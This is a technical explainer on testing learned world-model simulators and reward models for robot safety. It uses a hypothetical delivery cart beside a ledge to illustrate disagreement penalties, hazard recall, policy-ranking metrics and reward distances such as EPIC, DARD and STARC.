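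*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group at RWTH Aachen University, found that the approach does not carry over directly to simulators that compress images. The researchers studied the recurrent latent model behind the first three versions of Dreamer on four tasks with simulated bodies, with five training runs per task. They added an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement, generated 50-step rollouts, and carried out the same actions in the true environment.

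In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the error in the predicted body positions grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same low level, although the predictions were still wrong. The latent states had apparently drifted towards regions that the training data covered well. There the next step was easy to predict and the ensemble's copies agreed on it, so the level of disagreement gave no warning that the rollout had diverged from the real body's motion several steps earlier.

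The rollouts also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar regions tend to be ones where the agent does well. Their evidence for the drift is a set of two-dimensional plots, which they describe as qualitative, but they measured the growing error and inflated rewards directly.

A similar drift would be dangerous in all three uses of the cart's simulator. If a rollout starts with one wheel over the edge, the latent state may slide back to normal driving, because the recordings contain thousands of frames of normal driving and hardly any of tipping. A rater would see a recovery, the optimiser would count a delivery, and disagreement would fall as the scene became more ordinary. Summing disagreement over the rollout would preserve an early warning, but it would miss rollouts that begin in familiar states, where Berger and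 colleagues found little disagreement at any step.

### Scoring each transition

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the same kind of error in a toy driving task. The recordings never showed the car inside one forbidden area. When a rollout took the car into that area, the next frames showed it back in a safe place. A check of the predicted state alone would not detect the error, because that state was both safe and familiar.

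They therefore measure disagreement on each transition, taking the state and the action together. To set the threshold, they use a procedure called conformal prediction. They take recordings left out of training, find a high value of u in each, and choose a limit ε that most of these values stay below. This limits false alarms on behaviour like the recordings, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar transitions. The filter then scores each point in a rollout by

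min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ℓ(z) is a learned safety score for the latent state z, negative for known failures, and κ is a scaling constant. The result is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the transition is too unfamiliar. The filter evaluates a rollout mainly by its worst point, so a brief spike in disagreement still affects the result even if later frames look normal. If the filter predicts that a proposed action would make failure unavoidable, it substitutes a safer action.

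Tests on the toy car support scoring the transition rather than the predicted state alone. A filter based on the estimated familiarity of the predicted state recognised only 56 per cent of unsafe states, and including the action raised this to 87 per cent. A filter based on ensemble disagreement recognised 95 per cent, but raising its threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43 per cent.

In a harder task, a simulated arm working from camera images had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The table gives the results over 1,000 starting positions.

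| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar transitions only, trained on successful runs | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar transitions | 20% | 8% |

The third row is the closest to learning from careful recordings. With no recorded failures, treating everything unfamiliar as a failure prevented about a third of the accidents. Adding recorded failures improved safety further. The full filter overrode the arm's own policy 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the filter that used only recorded failures, so some of the extra safety came from the arm doing less. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar transition can still be wrong, so the low-disagreement errors in *Biased Dreams* remain unsolved.

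### When the penalty made collisions more common

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested whether disagreement can warn of danger. A simulated robot crosses a ten-metre-wide arena, using a laser scanner to detect eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, the robot compares 50 sequences of ten actions in a learned simulator and takes the first action of the best one. Wang added a penalty with weight λ for one of four signals and counted collisions over 200 runs.

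| Signal penalised | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Short time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Closeness to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The rise from 26 to 34 per cent is a little under two standard errors if the runs are independent. Wang used the same 200 layouts for every condition, which probably makes the comparison more precise. At the least, the uncertainty penalty did not help, and the advantage of the other signals is too large to be due to chance.

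Uncertainty was almost unrelated to danger in this task. Its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall and slightly negative near moving obstacles. An obstacle's movement is fairly easy to predict once the robot has detected it, while uncertainty can be higher in open space with few recordings. A planner that avoids uncertainty can therefore steer towards predictable obstacles.

The planner's objective partly explains this result. Apart from the signal under test, it includes only the distance to the goal and a small penalty for large actions, so nothing else in it discourages collisions. The uncertainty penalty had to substitute for a missing collision penalty, whereas MOPO subtracts its uncertainty penalty from a reward that can already penalise failure. Wang's experiment therefore shows that uncertainty is a poor substitute for knowing what is dangerous, but it doesn't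 test how well an uncertainty penalty protects a planner that has the right reward and a faulty simulator.

Average prediction error was uninformative here too. With a latent simulator that had half the error of a plain network, the robot earned about the same reward and collided in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 14 per cent for the plain network. With an ensemble whose error was between the two, it collided in 38 per cent. Increasing the plain network's training data from 25 to 400 runs cut its error by 70 per cent, but only reduced collisions from 16 to 14 per cent. Wang limits these conclusions to tasks in which the robot cannot observe everything and failure has a sharp boundary. In smooth, fully observed tasks, prediction error does track planning performance, and uncertainty penalties work more as intended.

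The signals that worked all required someone to know the hazard. Closeness to an obstacle is almost the definition of a collision, and the learned predictor was trained on about 50,000 transitions labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The cart has no such record of falls, and the nearest safe equivalent is a set of labels on its approaches to the edge.

### What disagreement can and cannot do for the cart

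Whether a penalty on disagreement protects the cart depends on what people have recorded.

| Recordings | Disagreement | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No edge trips, many inner trips | Probably high on the edge route | Keeps the cart off the ledge |
| Hundreds of edge trips, 5 in 100 ending in a fall | Low | Little, but the fall rate is already about right |
| 20 edge trips that happened to include no falls | Low | Little, although the simulator omits the hazard |
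| Many safe edge trips, few inner trips | Higher on the inner route | Pushes the cart towards the edge |

In the second case, the reward model still has to score a fall correctly. Disagreement between copies of the reward model might reveal a lack of labelled falls, but the copies can share an error if they all learned from the same misleading clips.

The uncertainty penalty should also be applied only after people have finished labelling, because otherwise it would steer questions away from situations the data covers poorly, as it does in Sim-OPRL. Even if the finished policy has high predicted reward and low estimated uncertainty, the model copies may all share the error it exploits. Only a comparison with real outcomes, such as the exploitability gap, can rule this out.

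## Testing the simulator before people label its output

Developers save work by comparing a simulator with reality before anyone labels its clips, because replacing the simulator later means replacing the labels too. Yu and colleagues propose a protocol for testing simulators that support decisions, and developers can run much of it at this stage. There is no learned reward yet, so the tests have to compare events, such as falls and deliveries, instead of returns.

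### Declaring what the simulator is for

The protocol starts from the decision contract, a written statement of the tasks, policies, action interface, horizon and use that the simulator has to support. The contract also lists the variables the simulator must get right. A contract for the cart might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the cart |
|---|---|
| Use | Clips for people to label, then choosing a route |
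| Tasks | Deliveries by the edge route and the inner route, in dry and wet weather |
| Policies | The operators' driving, deliberately poor driving, and whatever an optimiser later produces |
| Action interface | Steering and throttle commands, ten per second, sent directly to the motors |
| Horizon | A whole trip of 50 frames |
| Variables to preserve | Distance from wheel to edge, speed, falls, where the cargo lands, contact with a person |

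Choosing which policies to test on needs the most thought. Yu and colleagues recommend testing on the policies that produced the recordings, on fixed "anchor" policies that range from weak to strong, on policies that behave differently from the recordings, and on policies optimised inside the simulator. Before labelling there is no learned reward to optimise, but a developer can still optimise a policy for a crude objective, such as the fastest possible delivery, and see where the simulated cart goes.

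The action interface matters because some simulators learn from videos of people, and another network guesses which actions the people took. A test of such a system measures the quality of those guesses as well as the simulator.

### Different actions from one starting point

To test action fidelity, the developer puts the real cart and the simulated one in the same situation, sends both the same commands and compares what happens, then goes back to the start and tries other commands. Let τ be the real continuation and τ̂ the simulated one, and let Φ extract the contract's variables from either. Yu and colleagues define the interventional prediction error as

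IPE = E[d(Φ(τ̂), Φ(τ))]

where d measures the distance between the two sets of variables, and E averages over the starting points and action sequences in the test. "Interventional" means that the tester sets the actions, whatever the operators would have done.

Suppose the cart starts 30 cm from the drop. After a second of driving straight, the real cart is 30 cm away and the simulated one 29 cm. After a second of steering towards the drop, the real cart is 12 cm away and the simulated one 20 cm. The errors are 1 cm and 8 cm, so the IPE is 4.5 cm. Comparing the effect of the steering is more revealing, and Yu and colleagues also recommend it. Steering brings the real cart 18 cm closer to the drop than driving straight does, but the simulated cart only 9 cm closer, so the simulator underestimates the effect by half.

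Recordings can't always replace this test. Suppose operators take the edge route only when the stone feels dry underfoot, which the camera doesn't show. The recorded fall rate then applies only to dry stone, but a cart that chooses its own route will also take the edge when it's wet. Yu and colleagues point out that recordings reveal an action's effect only if they include whatever influenced the operator's choice and operators tried the action often enough. If either condition fails, someone has to carry out the actions to measure their effects.

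Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran a simple version of the test on a video simulator for robot arms. They moved the arm along one axis at a time, or only opened and closed the gripper. The generated arm followed these commands closely, although the training data contained no such sequences. The simulator was less reliable with objects. In one clip an orange disappeared, and in another an object turned into something else. Moving the arm through empty air is an easy test because an arm's movement follows almost directly from its commands, while an object's movement depends on contact. The equivalent for the cart would be steering around an open floor.

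Small differences in an action can be decisive once there is contact. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away after nearly identical approaches. It introduces a training method, action effect matching, that needs no return to the same starting point. The researchers added random noise to a robot's commands while it played with objects, and logged the noise. Let g be some feature of the noise minus its expected value, and φ a feature of the video, such as a change in its average brightness. The effect of the action on that feature is

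E[g × φ(video)]

and training brings this average for generated videos closer to the average for recorded ones. Suppose a simulator moves an object left whenever the real one moves right. Over many clips the real and simulated positions could have the same distribution, so comparing their averages would reveal nothing, but the product with the noise changes sign. The same calculation on held-out recordings would make a useful test.

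The method improved agreement with reality in all six combinations of simulator and robot tested. On a real single-arm robot, the correlation between simulated and real success rates rose from 0.468 to 0.790 for the DreamDojo simulator. Each success rate came from at most 12 episodes, so the individual correlations are rough. On a two-armed robot, DreamDojo without the method had the best FVD of any simulator tested, 183, but its correlation was only 0.325. Ctrl-World, with a much worse FVD of 396, reached 0.399.

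Random noise is harmless when a robot plays with blocks, but on a real ledge it would cause some of the falls the developer is trying to avoid. This test therefore also needs a safe copy of the ledge.

### Hazard recall and false alarms

Action fidelity averages over many situations, most of them harmless, so hazards need separate measures. Hazard recall is the share of real hazardous outcomes that the simulator also predicts from the same history and actions. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe real outcomes for which it predicts a hazardous outcome instead.

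Recall can be very low. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines a simulator after further training on successful runs in the test scene. The researchers gave it the actions from 71 real failures in a task with a cup, and 65 of the predicted futures looked like successes, as measured by distance in the latent space, so recall was 8 per cent. With the same recall and no false alarms, a simulator of the cart would predict a fall rate of 0.004 when the real rate was 0.05.

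These errors are not always visible in the video. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot fails to lift a milk carton. Given the same task, the video generator Wan2.2 showed a clean grasp and lift with no visual flaw. *MiraBench* attributes this to training mostly on recordings of successful attempts, from which the generator learned that lifts usually work.

A repair called CureWM reduced how often the simulator predicted success-like futures for failing actions, from 27 in 30 to 10 in 30. The average score for successful actions hardly changed, from 0.249 to 0.224, so the repaired simulator did not simply predict failure for every action. When only 24 more successful runs were added to the original simulator's training, all 15 failures in one evaluation still looked like successes.

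The result also depends on who or what decides that a clip shows a failure. For one set of 15 failing actions, the original simulator's recall was 2 in 15 by the latent-distance measure and 7 in 15 by majority judgement of the clips. The repaired simulator's recall was 9 in 15 by latent distance and 15 in 15 by majority judgement. People's judgement of the clips is more relevant for reward learning because people will supply the labels. But a planner that works on latent states may still behave as if the action had succeeded.

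When a hazard is partly random, even a perfect simulator can have low recall. Suppose 5 in 100 edge trips end in a fall and nothing at the start shows which ones. A perfect simulator, run once from the start of each recorded trip, would generate a fall for 5 per cent of the trips that really ended in one and 5 per cent of those that didn't, so its recall would be only 0.05. The developer should therefore measure recall on clips that start once the outcome is settled, such as after a wheel has gone over the edge. For whole trips, it makes more sense to compare the simulated and real rates of falls. IPE, like squared pixel error, gives a better score to a simulator that never generates the rare outcome.

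Where the outcome is settled, recall and false alarms together determine the simulated fall rate:

simulated rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

With a recall of 0.6 and no false alarms, the cart's simulated fall rate is 0.03, and the cart takes the edge route. If the simulator also invents a fall on 1 in 100 safe edge trips, the rate rises to 0.0395, and the cart takes the inner route. This is the right decision, but only because the false alarms partly offset the missed falls, and raters will see falls that follow from safe driving. False alarms on the inner route are more damaging. A false-alarm rate of f there reduces the route's value to 6 − 106f, so a rate above about 0.014 makes a correctly modelled edge route look better.

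### Whole policies, in reality and in the simulator

The next test runs complete policies. Each anchor policy drives the real cart and then the simulated one, where it has to react to generated frames. Let J(π) be a policy's real score and Ĵ(π) its score in the simulator. For n policies, Yu and colleagues define the full-horizon value error as

FVE = (1/n) Σ |Ĵ(πᵢ) − J(πᵢ)|

and the pairwise ranking accuracy as

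PRA = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ 1[(Ĵ(πᵢ) − Ĵ(πⱼ)) (J(πᵢ) − J(πⱼ)) > 0]

The second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different policies, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. PRA is the share of pairs that the simulator puts in the right order. Before labelling, the score can be the rate of a single event, such as a fall. The table compares one policy for each route, using the cart's full reward, to show how the two measures can disagree. The real values are 4.5 for the edge route and 6 for the inner route.

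| Fall rate in the simulator | Edge route in the simulator | FVE | PRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 5.6 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −45 | 24.75 | 1 |

The simulator in the last row has by far the largest value error but ranks the routes correctly.

Many robotics papers report a correlation instead. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' results over 4,188 simulated rollouts and their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests. That is strong evidence about ranking, but a correlation stays the same if every simulated result is too high or too low by the same factor. If three ledges have fall rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and the simulator gives them 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the correlation is perfect, but the cart would wrongly take the edge route on the first two. A calibration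 test would catch this error because it checks whether events that the simulator gives a 1 per cent chance happen 1 per cent of the time.

Quevedo and colleagues found that a simulator can underestimate one policy's success rate and overestimate another's. Their simulator had to predict success rates in LIBERO, and a vision-language model judged success in the generated clips. The simulator was trained partly on runs of OpenVLA, a robot-control policy, and it underestimated OpenVLA's success rate on all four groups of tasks. When they added random noise to OpenVLA's actions, the simulator overestimated the success rate.

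| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, easiest group of tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, hardest group of tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| OpenVLA with a little noise, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with the most noise, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the simulator kept the right order among the groups of tasks and among the noise levels. But the order is wrong when the two experiments are combined. Averaged over the four groups, plain OpenVLA succeeds 67 per cent of the time in LIBERO and 42 per cent in the learned simulator. The slightly noisy version almost always fails in LIBERO but succeeds 50 per cent of the time in the learned simulator. The standard errors are large enough for chance to explain this reversal, but the learned simulator still didn't reproduce the large difference between the two policies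 in LIBERO. Wu and colleagues warn of this risk, that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states.

*WorldGym*, a later paper by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, tested policies for real robots and found that success rates in the simulator correlated highly with real ones. Other groups have adopted the test. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses it with three policies, 17 tasks and an AI judge that sees only the first, middle and last frames of a 40-frame rollout. Three frames are usually enough to see whether a robot has moved an object into a bowl. But the judge could easily miss a cart that clips someone's foot between those frames and drives on, so it should see every frame when looking for hazards.

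*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports the largest comparison with real robots cited here. The team adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views from a two-armed robot's planned movements. They compared its predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would harm performance the most, followed by a new background and then toys lying nearby.

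The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest real difference in success among the pairs that include that policy and that the simulator puts in the wrong order, then averages over policies. A reversal between two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to the score, which seems right when the goal is to choose a policy. Yu and colleagues use the same name for a version that counts places in the ranking, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

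The Gemini team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. They edited dangerous objects into photographs of a scene and ran the policy in simulation from the edited images. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. This is a good way to find hazards, but the team gives only examples and doesn't count how many real hazards the simulator missed or how many false alarms it produced. Clips lasted only eight seconds, and sometimes an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

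*Inertial Video World Models* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five simulators with four policies that open and close drawers. It ran 144 trials in each simulator and compared the outcomes with published results from a real robot.

| Simulator | Average error in success rate, percentage points | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| InertialWorld | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| WorldGym | 20.6 | 21.7 |
| Vid2World | 29.0 | 21.3 |
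| RLVR-World | 31.7 | 22.0 |
| DriftWorld | 42.1 | 20.8 |

InertialWorld, Gao and colleagues' own system, carries the existing scene forward at each step instead of redrawing it. It had the smallest error for every policy and ranked all four correctly, though two of them, at 55.6 and 58.3 per cent, were too close to tell apart with 36 trials each. Ranking the simulators by PSNR would have identified the best and worst, but it would have put RLVR-World second. The real and simulated trials started from different scenes, which may account for some of the error.

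A simulator with an average error of 15 points can be accurate enough to tell a poor policy from a good one. But the cart's true fall rate is only 1.4 points above the break-even rate, so its simulator needs to predict falls much more accurately. A developer should also repeat the test after changing the simulator's training data, its memory or how it represents actions. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study with more than 324,000 rollouts, finds that a simulator's reliability as a judge of policies depends on all three.

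### How many real trips the test takes

Simulating five thousand trips takes little compute and would give the simulated fall rate to within about 0.6 of a percentage point, but the real rate is harder to determine.

If the true rate is 0.05, the chance of seeing at least one fall in n edge trips is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 95 per cent at n = 59. Showing that the ledge is safe enough takes more trips. At the break-even rate of 4/110, the chance of n trips without a fall is (1 − 4/110)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 81. So 81 trips without a fall show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below break-even. If one trip ends in a fall, the developer needs 129 trips in total for the same confidence.

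This test rarely passes a dangerous ledge. At a true fall rate of 0.05, the cart has only a 1.6 per cent chance of completing 81 trips without falling. But the test also rejects many safe ledges. At a true fall rate of 0.01, the edge route is worth taking, yet the cart has a 56 per cent chance of falling at least once in 81 trips.

More data may still not show which route is better. After 5 falls in 100 real trips, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall rate runs from about 0.016 to 0.113, which includes the break-even rate. Simulated rates of 0.02 and 0.10 would both be consistent with the trial, although they lead to different routes.

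If the simulator reproduces all of 10 real falls, its hazard recall could still be as low as 0.74 at the same confidence level. To be 95 per cent confident that recall is above 0.9, the developer needs the simulator to reproduce all of 29 real falls. At 5 falls in 100 trips, collecting that many falls would take about 580 trips along the edge.

### Getting falls without breaking carts

Nobody should send a new cart over the edge 29 times to test a simulator, and there are several ways to avoid it.

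Recorded accidents are the most direct substitute. An operator of older carts may have years of footage, and every clip of a fall can go into the recall test. To estimate the fall rate, the developer also needs the total number of trips, because people rarely report trips on which nothing happened. The developer also has to check whether the older carts gripped and steered like the new one.

A cheap replica can produce both falls and safe trips. A light cart on a low step with foam underneath could fall hundreds of times. The developer can also split the fall rate into the chance that a wheel crosses the edge and the chance that a crossing ends in a fall. The developer can measure the first with the real cart by taping an outline of the ledge to a flat floor. If a wheel crosses the tape on 6 trips in 100, and 5 in 6 crossings on the step end in a fall, the overall fall rate is 0.05. A policy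 that reacts to the sight of a drop may drive differently beside tape, so replaying commands from real trips is safer. Neither the foam nor the tape can reproduce the effect of a loose stone.

A physics simulator written by engineers makes exact resets easy, and a developer can run any policy in it without risk. But it must first model the hazard being tested reliably. A rigid cart tipping over an edge is fairly simple to model, while the Gemini team note that soft objects and people are much harder. The simulator's grip and fall rates are also only as accurate as the measurements they are based on.

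The developer can still use the physics simulator to test how the learned simulator is built. The developer generates recordings in it, removes all the falls to imitate careful operators, trains a second learned simulator on the rest, and counts how many of the removed falls this second simulator reproduces. A low count would be a strong warning about the version trained on real recordings, but a high count would be weaker evidence in its favor, because real ledges vary in ways the physics simulator leaves out.

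### Pass marks

Yu and colleagues prefer to report each kind of test separately. For a leaderboard that needs one number, they suggest a score that is zero unless the simulator passes three gates, which correspond to levels L4 to L6 of their ladder. Their example is for table-top robot tasks that end in success or failure.

| Gate | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Action fidelity | Puts the effects of different actions in the right order at least 70 per cent of the time |
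| Outcomes | Expected calibration error of at most 0.15 |
| Policy ranking | PRA of at least 0.75 |

Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often the event happened. A simulator that passes all three gates receives a weighted average of its scores, with 40 per cent of the weight on whether it improves real decisions and 20 per cent on each of the gated qualities. Yu and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise fixing them in advance for each field, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

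These marks would be far too lenient for the cart. Consider a simulator that handles steering well but never generates a fall. It passes the action gate. It predicts that every edge trip will succeed when 95 per cent really do, so its calibration error is at most 0.05. Now compare four policies. Always using the edge is really worth 4.5, but 10 in the simulator. The other three have the same value in both: 6 for always using the inner route, 3 for completing it half the time, and 0 for never moving. The simulator misorders only the edge and inner-route policies, which is one pair in six, so its PRA is 0.83. It passes every gate, yet a cart using its top-ranked policy would always take the edge.

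A simulator for reward learning therefore needs an extra pass/fail test for each hazard in the contract. For the cart, the developer could require a recall above 0.9 once a wheel is over the edge, and a simulated fall rate on the same side of break-even as the real one. The simulator should meet the recall requirement before people label its output. The fall rate check can wait until planning if people label falls and deliveries separately. Yu and colleagues say that average results are not enough where safety is critical, and that developers should also test the worst cases.

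Even the ordinary gates are difficult to apply on real hardware. As a minimum, Yu and colleagues suggest a few table-top tasks with repeated starting positions, three to five policies of clearly different strength, and a check of whether the simulator's highest-scoring plans work when a robot carries them out. They admit that this is much weaker than their full protocol. Three policies give only three pairs, so a PRA of at least 0.75 requires getting all three right, which a simulator that ranked policies at random would do one time in six. With five policies, a random ranking would still pass about one time in nine.

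## Testing the learned reward and the policy before deployment

A simulator that reproduces falls at the right rate can still lead to a wrong reward model, because people may misread its clips or the reward model may learn the wrong cue from them. An optimiser may also find behaviour that nobody has labelled. Developers can test for these problems before release, starting with checks that don't put any carts at risk.

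### Labelling real clips and their generated copies

For the first test, the developer starts the simulator from the opening frame of a real recording, feeds it the recorded actions, and asks people to label both the recording and the simulation. Rahtz and colleagues made pairs like this to illustrate their simulator, with the real frames in one row and the predicted frames below. Raters shouldn't see the two versions together, because someone who has just watched the real cart fall will look for a fall in the simulation. As with hazard recall, clips of a partly random hazard should start once the outcome is certain.

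Suppose people label 200 pairs of cart clips.

| | Copy labelled unsafe | Copy labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip labelled unsafe | 12 | 8 |
| Real clip labelled safe | 2 | 178 |

The labels for the real clips and their simulated copies agree on 190 of 200 pairs, or 95 per cent. But of the 20 real clips that people called unsafe, 8 had simulated copies that looked safe. A simulator whose clips always looked safe would still reach 90 per cent agreement, so the developer should report agreement on the unsafe clips separately.

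Raters also disagree about the same clip. But if two raters differ on only 1 in 20 of the real unsafe clips, their inconsistency can't explain a difference of 8 in 20 between the real clips and the simulator's copies. Someone should check where the wheel is in each of those 8 copies. If it is on the ledge, the simulator predicted the wrong outcome. If it is over the edge but too blurred to notice, the simulator predicted the right outcome and the image needs to be clearer.

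### Scoring real frames near the hazard

The next test runs the reward model on real frames. For their navigation task, Reddy and colleagues measured the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good, and the share of unsafe states that it classified as unsafe. They calculated both on a separate set of 100 expert and 100 random runs, balanced across good, neutral and unsafe states. The first measure matters because an agent that maximises reward will seek out states that the reward model wrongly classifies as good.

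The balance of the test set also matters, because a low average error can hide failures on rare, dangerous frames. If 5 in 1,000 frames in an ordinary sample show a wheel over the edge, and the reward model scores those 5 at 0 instead of −100 but scores the rest correctly, its average error is only 0.5 on a 110-point scale.

A developer can safely collect real frames of a drop by using a cart with its motors off and a strap around it. Someone moves the cart from 50 cm away until one wheel hangs over the edge, taking a photograph every centimetre. The developer then plots the reward model's score against distance, both for these photographs and for generated frames of the same positions. If the score falls at 15 cm in the generated frames but only at 3 cm in the real ones, the reward model may be relying on something the simulator adds near drops, such as blur. In a system like that of Rahtz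 and colleagues, where the reward model scores only generated frames, those scores determine how the cart behaves, and the scores on real frames help to locate the fault.

### Comparing two reward functions with EPIC

Testers can sometimes compare the learned reward with a reference reward. In a game, this is the programmed reward. For a real cart, it could be a second reward model fitted to a small set of careful labels on real footage.

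Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring how well the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can mislead. The policy can do badly because training failed, even though the reward is good, or do well because the test never exposed a fault in the reward. For example, suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so the mistake appears only when A is unavailable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

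Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work either. Doubling every reward, for example, can make the difference large but changes no decision. The same is true of potential shaping, which adds a term that depends on a function Φ of the state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, Φ could rise as the cart gets closer to its destination, so that the cart receives a small extra reward for each metre of progress. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on where the run started, so the ranking of policies does not change.

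Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), ignores both changes. It first removes the shaping from each reward function:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E averages over an action A and two states, S and S′, each drawn independently. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls such a distance a pseudometric, meaning that two different functions can have a distance of 0.

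One of Gleave and colleagues' examples resembles the cart's problem. In a small grid with a cliff, two reward functions lead to the same route if the agent always moves as intended. If it sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the cliff worthwhile. Training a policy in the grid without slipping would not reveal the difference between the reward functions, but their EPIC distance of 0.27 does.

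The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one depends on which transitions the developer includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matches the true one except near a false goal, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, because neither often went near the false goal. On a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

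A learned reward can also lead to a wrong decision when its distance from the true reward is small. Suppose it sets the penalty for a fall at 50 instead of 100. If edge deliveries, inner deliveries and falls are equally common in the comparison, and the shaping step is left out, the distance is only 0.014. But the cart now takes the edge route and loses 1.5 per trip. EPIC gives an upper limit on the loss that shrinks to zero with the distance, but the limit is proportional to the size of the rewards, and a loss of 1.5 is small next to a penalty of 100. The developer should therefore also check directly that the learned penalty is above the break-even value of 70.

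### DARD and STARC

Because EPIC draws its states independently, it asks for the reward of impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model has never seen anything like this, so its answers are arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD, the dynamics-aware reward distance, which draws the next states from a model of the dynamics:

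C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

In a task where the agent must avoid bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues fitted a reward model that trained policies as well as the true reward did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. In a robot arm task, a reward model learned from preferences was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one learned by regression, but policies trained on it earned 33, compared with 82 for the regression model. The regression model was closer under DARD.

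DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model dominates the comparison. In a maze with short time steps, DARD gave a fairly good reward model a distance of 0.195, while EPIC gave it 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made the steps five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. DARD could have the same problem with a cart that acts ten times a second, at least away from the edge.

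Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. The definition requires one more kind of equivalence. If an action can have several outcomes, only its average reward affects the ranking of policies, so moving reward between the outcomes makes no difference as long as the average stays the same. One way to remove both this and shaping is

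c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows the dynamics and V is the value of any fixed policy under R. The developer then rescales the two results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and Abate use a version that runs from 0, for the same ranking, to 1, for the opposite ranking.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance bounds the most true return that can be lost by switching to a policy the learned reward prefers. As a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, this worst-case loss is at most a constant times the distance and at least a smaller constant times the distance. Any metric that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric.

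In larger worlds, the developer has to estimate the distance from samples. For a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance is 0, because noise in the estimate always adds to the distance. The estimates still ranked the candidate rewards correctly, so they are better for choosing between reward models than for certifying one.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
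|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores positive scaling and shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores how an action's average reward is split between outcomes | No | No | Yes |
| Uses the dynamics | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main difficulty | Scores impossible transitions | Noise when nearby rewards are alike | Hard to estimate in large worlds |

### Distances calculated in a faulty simulator

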